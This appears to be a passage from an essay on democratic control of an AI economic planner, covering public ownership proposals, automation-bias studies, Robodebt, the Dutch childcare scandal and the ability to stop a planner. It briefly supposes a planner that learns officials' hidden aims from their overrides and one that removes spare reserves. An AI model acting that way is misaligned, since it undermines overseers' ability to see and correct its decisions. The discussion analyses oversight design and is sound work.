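The evidence doesn't show that voters are powerless. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the data behind the Gilens and Page study and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of policies. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. But the data covered only policies that pollsters thought worth asking the public about. A weight inside a planner gets far less attention, and companies probably have the most influence over decisions that hardly anyone else is watching.

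Veitch argues that AI is escaping the law altogether, because a court can't punish an algorithm or treat it as a person. That seems too pessimistic, since a court can still hold the algorithm's owner responsible, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it required a credit-rating firm to explain its automated decision.

### Half the shares for the public

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares, as AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) explains. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a public fund worth about $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. Shared among about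 340 million people, that would be a little over $1,000 each.

Under the bill, seven commissioners would vote the shares. Congress would draw up a list of candidates, the president would nominate people from it, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and there would be seats for labour, AI safety, privacy, public safety and fund management. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They, not the voters, would decide how much each goal counts against the others.

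With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal at a shareholders' meeting but not pass one alone, and directors make most decisions without asking shareholders. In a company like Anthropic, the fund might get less than half. If it received half the ordinary shares and no part of the founders' special share, it would have about 25% of the general votes. The bill calls for the fund to receive stock in exact proportion to what is outstanding, and a court might have to decide how that applies to the founders' single share.

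The fund would also give the public mixed motives. Sanders wants people to be able to slow AI down, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But if the commissioners blocked a profitable product and the fund lost a tenth of its value, everyone's annual payment would fall by about $100. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from company dividends, and many AI companies make no profit, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes. So the commissioners would have good reason to push for profits first. Critics of the bill point out that Norway's public fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to 10% of any company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

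The bill has almost no chance of passing the current Congress. Sanders told reporters that talks with AI executives are difficult partly because their companies can spend against opponents in elections. Milder versions have more support. President Trump has spoken of a partnership between AI companies and the public, and OpenAI has proposed a fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI's growth. A stake without votes would make people richer but give them no more say over the systems' goals.

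Public ownership may not be enough, even with votes. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (July 2026) criticises the left for assuming that state control would make AI reflect the popular will. The essay notes that Trump also wants public stakes, and argues that people should have a say according to how deeply AI affects them, rather than have elected officials govern it on their behalf. It agrees with the economist Cecilia Rikap that owning a company is different from controlling it. The Anthropic figures support this view, as does the example of the Soviet Union, where the public nominally owned the factories but could not stop them from making tinned seaweed.

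### State ownership and officials' own interests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Robert Gmeiner and Mario Harper expect a state-controlled AI planner to serve the people who run it. They argue that AI could ease some of the old problems of calculation but would make the political ones worse. Elected officials would set the goals, but programmers would have to turn those goals into objectives and limits, and officials would have only the programmers' word for what the program did. Politicians would take the blame for decisions they didn't control. The people who collect the planner's data would have a separate source of power.

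They also describe how a planner could pick up officials' private aims. When people keep adjusting a learning system's recommendations, the system can infer what they really want. Suppose a minister overrules every proposal to close a factory in her own district. After a few years the planner may stop proposing such closures, and no auditor will find an improper order because she no longer needs to give one. A record of every time an official overruled the planner would help expose this, if someone outside the ministry kept it.

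Gmeiner and Harper conclude that comprehensive planning is incompatible with democratic government. They don't test this conclusion. Much of their argument would apply equally to a company's executives and programmers, though people can leave a company more easily than a fully planned economy.

Acemoglu also worries about concentrated power and cites the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people. He writes in Project Syndicate that Stalin had enough information and caused the famine by using it to take as much grain as he could, not by miscalculating. A better planning system might only have helped Stalin find more. Acemoglu doesn't think private ownership is safe either, since Google and Microsoft also centralise information and control of data keeps competitors out. He would use regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed, to keep information and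 decisions dispersed.

### Cooperatives and public computers

In a cooperative, each member has one vote regardless of how much money they have invested, so the people who use a system or work with it can choose its managers. But this does not guarantee that they will control it. In Yugoslavia, managers and experts dominated the meetings of the workers' councils. A cooperative also answers only to its members. If glassworkers owned their factory, they would probably vote to keep it open even if the rest of the country needed the energy more.

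Cooperatives would also have difficulty raising enough money. If ten million people each put $1,000 into an AI cooperative, it would have $10 billion, about as much as the four largest American investors planned to spend every five days in 2026. Cooperatives that pool data need less money, but they face the problem Kasy describes. A planner can learn a pattern from people who stay outside the cooperative, so its members can't bargain effectively unless nearly everyone joins.

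Public computing is a more modest option, in which the state owns some machines and lets universities, unions and citizens' groups use them. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that they trained on a public supercomputer and that anyone can download. It doesn't compete with the best commercial models. People could still use public machines to check an official plan's certificate or calculate a rival plan, but they couldn't make a cement works carry it out.

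| Form of ownership | Who sets the objective | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Founders and directors | Change supplier or press for a law |
| Public shareholding | Directors, under pressure from public commissioners | Receive dividends and block some decisions through the commissioners |
| State ownership | Ministers and the programmers who interpret them | Vote the government out |
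| Cooperative | An elected board | Vote directly, but only as members |
| Public computing | Whoever is using the machines | Check the official plan and calculate others |

A country could combine these arrangements. Public computers seem worth having alongside any of the others, because they cost relatively little and let outsiders challenge whoever owns the planner. If the state owns the planner, it should probably not be the only body running the public computers.

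### When production needs fewer people

Besides votes and shares, the public can have power because the economy depends on its work. In August 1980, shipyard workers in the Polish city of Gdańsk went on strike. Poland had a planned economy and no free elections, but the planners needed ships and couldn't build them without the workers, who forced the government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government banned the union after imposing martial law in December 1981. After further strikes, it negotiated with Solidarity again in 1989 and agreed to partly free elections.

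Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this kind of power without a coup or a machine rebellion. States and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes, buy goods and fight wars. If AI takes over most of these roles, a government can collect its revenue from automated industries and has less reason to educate people or listen to them. It also no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse an order. These effects reinforce one another, since those who gain economically can use their money to change laws and shape public opinion.

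A planner can express this argument in shadow prices. In the town that makes food and flats, labour has a shadow price of 0.4, so a strike that withdraws 10 units of labour lowers the plan's score by 4 points. If machines did so much of the work that labour was no longer scarce, its shadow price would be zero and the same strike would not lower the score. Veitch describes investment in AI as a bet that the value of human labour will fall. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people who expect little reward for their skills may spend less time acquiring them, which would also leave fewer citizens able to question a plan.

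One reply is that political power doesn't depend on work. Pensioners no longer work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This shows that free elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on their children's work, and nobody knows how secure their vote would be if the state needed almost no one's work.

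Ownership might also replace labour as a source of income and influence, as Sanders and OpenAI suggest in different ways. That would help only as long as courts and officials enforced people's shares, whereas a strike works even against a government that ignores the law.

Others doubt that human labour will lose its value so completely. People may continue to prefer human carers, teachers and judges, who could still strike. But their power would be narrower. A strike by theatre actors, for example, would do little to stop a planner from moving electricity away from hospitals.

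Oil states offer the closest thing to a test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such effect. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy, but it had free elections, strong unions and independent courts long before it found the oil. If that order of events protected its democracy, citizens should secure their votes, shares and rights of inspection while the economy still needs their work.

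## Whether the public can stop or change a plan

Rights to vote and inspect records protect people only if a complaint can lead to a different plan. If, for example, a planner cuts a rural bus depot's diesel by a third and patients start to miss hospital appointments, somebody has to notice the common cause. That person then needs standing, a recognised right to complain, even though the decision was about diesel and didn't mention her. Her complaint has to reach a body with the power to restore the diesel. That body also needs a workable alternative plan, because the diesel must come from some other use.

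If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of justified complaints succeed (0.8⁴). A single missing step can block every complaint. Boston was able to shelve its new school timetable 16 days after approving it partly because the old one still worked.

### Daily plans and four-year elections

A planner that revises its plan daily makes about 1,461 revisions between elections held every four years. Voters then give one verdict on all those plans, along with everything else the government has done. Having an official approve the plan each day wouldn't help much. If the plan covers 50,000 goods and she has eight hours to approve it, she can spend just over half a second on each.

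Most daily changes, such as sending more flour to bakeries before a holiday, don't need approval. But a mistake can spread much faster than anyone can correct it. If a false figure cuts off heating fuel to 50 more households each day, and a court takes 18 months to rule, about 27,000 households will have lost their fuel by then. A tribunal that could suspend the decision within ten days would limit the number to 500. If every appeal automatically suspended a decision, though, a factory could delay a cut to its energy supply for as long as it kept appealing.

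### Officials placed over automated decisions

Governments often rely on an official who can overrule the machine. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that use this safeguard. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

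Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve every recommendation. A right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they have that right. Officials with real discretion often accept bad advice and overrule good advice.

Officials can also be blamed for a system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

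Later experiments mostly support Green's view that people defer too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, using questions that the AI adviser usually got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without the adviser declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the adviser cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised the average confidence score from 29.6 to 75.9. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem only modestly. Answering questions about films is very different from public administration, but an official who signs a plan also needs to be able to say that she doesn't know whether it is right.

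Professionals make similar mistakes in their own field. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with every answer labelled right or wrong and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved 8, teachers who thought the 5 came from AI gave marks that were on average 22% further from 8 than those who thought it came from a colleague, after statistical adjustment (about 14% in the raw averages). When the work deserved 2, the supposed source made no significant difference. If officials treat plans in the same way, they may be most likely to miss AI errors that give people too little.

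Telling officials that a system is biased may not help either. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, along with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These professionals followed the advice as often as others followed a fairer AI. Participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Officials in a planning ministry might put the ministry's interests first in the same way.

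Training may help people judge when to trust an algorithm's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public on a simulated task of identifying military targets. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm, though the researchers couldn't prove that training caused the difference. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But noticing errors doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who didn't see the recommendations.

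Green mentions another promising method, having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. This could work for a loan or a school mark, but no official could draft a national plan each morning to compare with the planner's.

Green would therefore put the main safeguard before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm's use in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and win public approval. This seems a better approach for an AI planner too, though the public would also have to approve later changes to its goals or software.

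European law still relies heavily on human officials. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, reports that the duties for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits were postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027.

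### Two systems that governments were slow to stop

Australia and the Netherlands both took years to correct automated systems that harmed large numbers of people. These systems handled benefits and debts, not economic planning. The central mistake in Australia's system was simple arithmetic, which did not require AI.

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, was meant to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. Officials often had only a person's annual income from tax records, so the scheme spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015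 to November 2019. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

Victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers repeatedly raised concerns about the scheme, according to the Prime Minister's statement. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. But his ruling decided only one person's case, the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, and the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The ombudsman's office didn't stop it either, and a later public inquiry criticised the office in its final report, according to the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

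Legal action ended Robodebt, after the same government had won both national elections held while the scheme was running, in 2016 and 2019. In November 2019, with a case before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and the court then declared such a debt unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled the debts and apologised. The scheme had lasted about 1,600 days, long enough for a planner that makes a new plan each day to make about 1,600. The opposition had promised a public inquiry and set one up after winning the 2022 election.

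That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. They included a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, published rules that independent experts could examine, a body to audit such systems, and the publication of tribunal rulings with wider implications. Publishing such rulings would be especially useful with an AI planner, since one household's appeal over a fuel quota might reveal a false figure that affects thousands of others.

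From 2012, the Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes on childcare benefit forms or paid too little of their own share of the cost. It also treated dual nationality as suspicious and stopped payments without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). An algorithm helped select people for investigation. Parents who made a small mistake could have to repay everything they had received.

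Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began to challenge the tax office in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of about 230 families in 2017. The wrongful accusations became widely known in 2018, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for answers. The courts also failed the parents, with the highest administrative court accepting the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports.

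The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021, which showed that parliament could hold a government responsible. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the March election, and he stayed in office until 2024.

Compensation has also gone wrong. The state promised each family at least €30,000, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 people who weren't victims received it, which would come to at least €600 million. Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Of 722 families that had asked for help, only 30 had gained extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were back home. A planner that recorded whom each decision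 affected would make victims easier to find, but compensating them can't replace stopping the harm quickly.

Robodebt also suggests that officials would be more useful reporting recurring mistakes than approving each decision. The public servants who objected could see the same mistake across many cases, which is probably easier to recognise than an error in a single recommendation. The Royal Commission wanted managers to consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. In a planned economy, bus drivers and nurses could also report recurring mistakes, as long as somebody outside the planning ministry received the reports.

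### Central banks as a model

Central banks are the closest working example of experts making economic decisions under a public mandate. They set short-term interest rates, which affect prices, jobs and the cost of borrowing. In the United States, Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed decides how, and in 2012 it set its own inflation target of 2%. In Britain the government sets the target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter when inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. A planning ministry could have a similar duty to explain itself whenever hospital waiting times passed a published limit.

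Congress can also question the Fed's chair, who testifies twice a year, and the Senate votes on each governor's appointment. But lawmakers can't dismiss a governor over a rate decision they disagree with. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026) explains.

President Trump tested that protection in August 2025 when he tried to dismiss a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over unproven allegations of mortgage fraud. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay while she contested her removal. It ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her the procedural protections the law requires, according to American Banker's *Supreme Court allows Cook to remain at Federal Reserve*. On the same day, the court made it easier for presidents to dismiss members of other independent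 agencies, as Mueller (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*. An American planning board might therefore lack the Fed's protection. If a president could dismiss its members at will, voters would know whom to hold responsible, but the president could also press the board to send scarce cement to a swing state before an election.

Critics argue that central banks already make choices that belong to elected politicians. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should not delegate major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds, which tended to raise the price of shares and houses and so benefited people who already owned them. Workers who lose their jobs because interest rates rose have no right to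 appeal. Critics also object that American law prevents Congress's auditors from reviewing the Fed's monetary policy deliberations.

These problems would be much worse with an AI planner, because almost every part of a production plan affects who gains and who loses. The Fed's rate-setting committee has 32 scheduled meetings in four years, while an AI planner that revised its plan daily would make 1,461 revisions. The public can see whether inflation is near 2%, but could not judge a whole plan by any single number. The central-bank model would suit a planner better if voters or parliament first chose among complete plans and let the board make only small adjustments to the chosen one.

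### Voting and leaving

Customers and firms in a market can also protect themselves by leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted this option, exit, with voice, which includes complaining and voting. Leaving doesn't require a majority or a lawyer. If 30% of a company's tenants dislike how it maintains their flats and can move elsewhere, the company loses 30% of its customers. If a single planner runs all housing and the other 70% are satisfied, the same tenants may lose every vote. Similarly, a builder whose steel always arrives late would have no other supplier to switch to.

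But leaving doesn't always improve the service. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers most likely to demand improvements left, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses. A competing planner that received the same budget however many people left would have just as little reason to improve.

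Having several planners could preserve some choice if households and firms could switch between them and take their resources with them. A town unhappy with its bus service could then move its transport budget to another planner. Switching would work better for housing repairs or furniture than for a railway network, which everybody has to share. The planners would also need some way to divide scarce materials such as cement. They could buy them from one another, which would bring back a market, or a central body could allocate them, but nobody could switch away from that body.

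Planners might also compete for customers who cost less to serve instead of providing a better service. Delivering medicine costs less per person in a city than on scattered farms, so rural households might be left with only one planner. Extra funding for expensive areas would help. Switching planners would give people little choice if every planner used the same model or rented computers from the same owner. Even with real competition, people would need to vote on problems such as air pollution, which they can't escape by changing planner.

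### Keeping the ability to stop

People can credibly threaten to stop a planner only if they can manage without it for a while. Continuing to use yesterday's plan could work for flour for several weeks, but not for an electricity grid that needs a new schedule every five minutes. For a longer stoppage, a country would need trained staff, an older system that still worked, and stocks to cover shortages during the switch.

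Better preparation reduces the stocks a country needs. In the hypothetical cases below, the stock needed is the number of days until normal supply returns multiplied by the share of supply lost in the meantime.

| What the country has kept | Days to restore supply | Supply lost meanwhile | Stock needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained staff and a working older system | 10 | 20% | 2 days |
| The older system, but no trained staff | 60 | 50% | 30 days |
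| Neither | 200 | 70% | 140 days |

Countries already keep some reserves of this kind. Members of the International Energy Agency that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Skills are harder to keep in reserve than oil. Green cites research showing that people's skills deteriorate when machines take over part of their work, so staff who haven't drawn up a plan for five years may no longer be able to draw one up.

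Regular practice with the older system would help. Each month, one district in twenty, chosen by lot, could use it to run buses and food deliveries. Staff would keep their skills, and the public could see how well each system performed. The exercise would probably reduce output somewhat, and residents would need protection from serious shortages. Spare staff and stocks lower a plan's score in every year when nothing goes wrong, so an AI planner would tend to eliminate them unless people made them a requirement of the plan.

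Even a planner that performs badly may be hard to stop. Researchers in Finland found that generative AI projects in public administration often continue because people can offer so many justifications for them, not because the tools work well, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*. One remedy is to make the planner's legal powers lapse unless parliament renews them. The law governing Britain's armed forces already expires unless Parliament renews it at least every five years. A similar rule for the planner would shift the burden of winning a vote from its opponents to its supporters.

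If members of parliament believe that shops will run out of food within a week of stopping the planner, they will probably renew its powers when they expire, however badly it has performed. An expiry date therefore gives them little choice unless the country has the staff, systems and stocks to manage without the planner.
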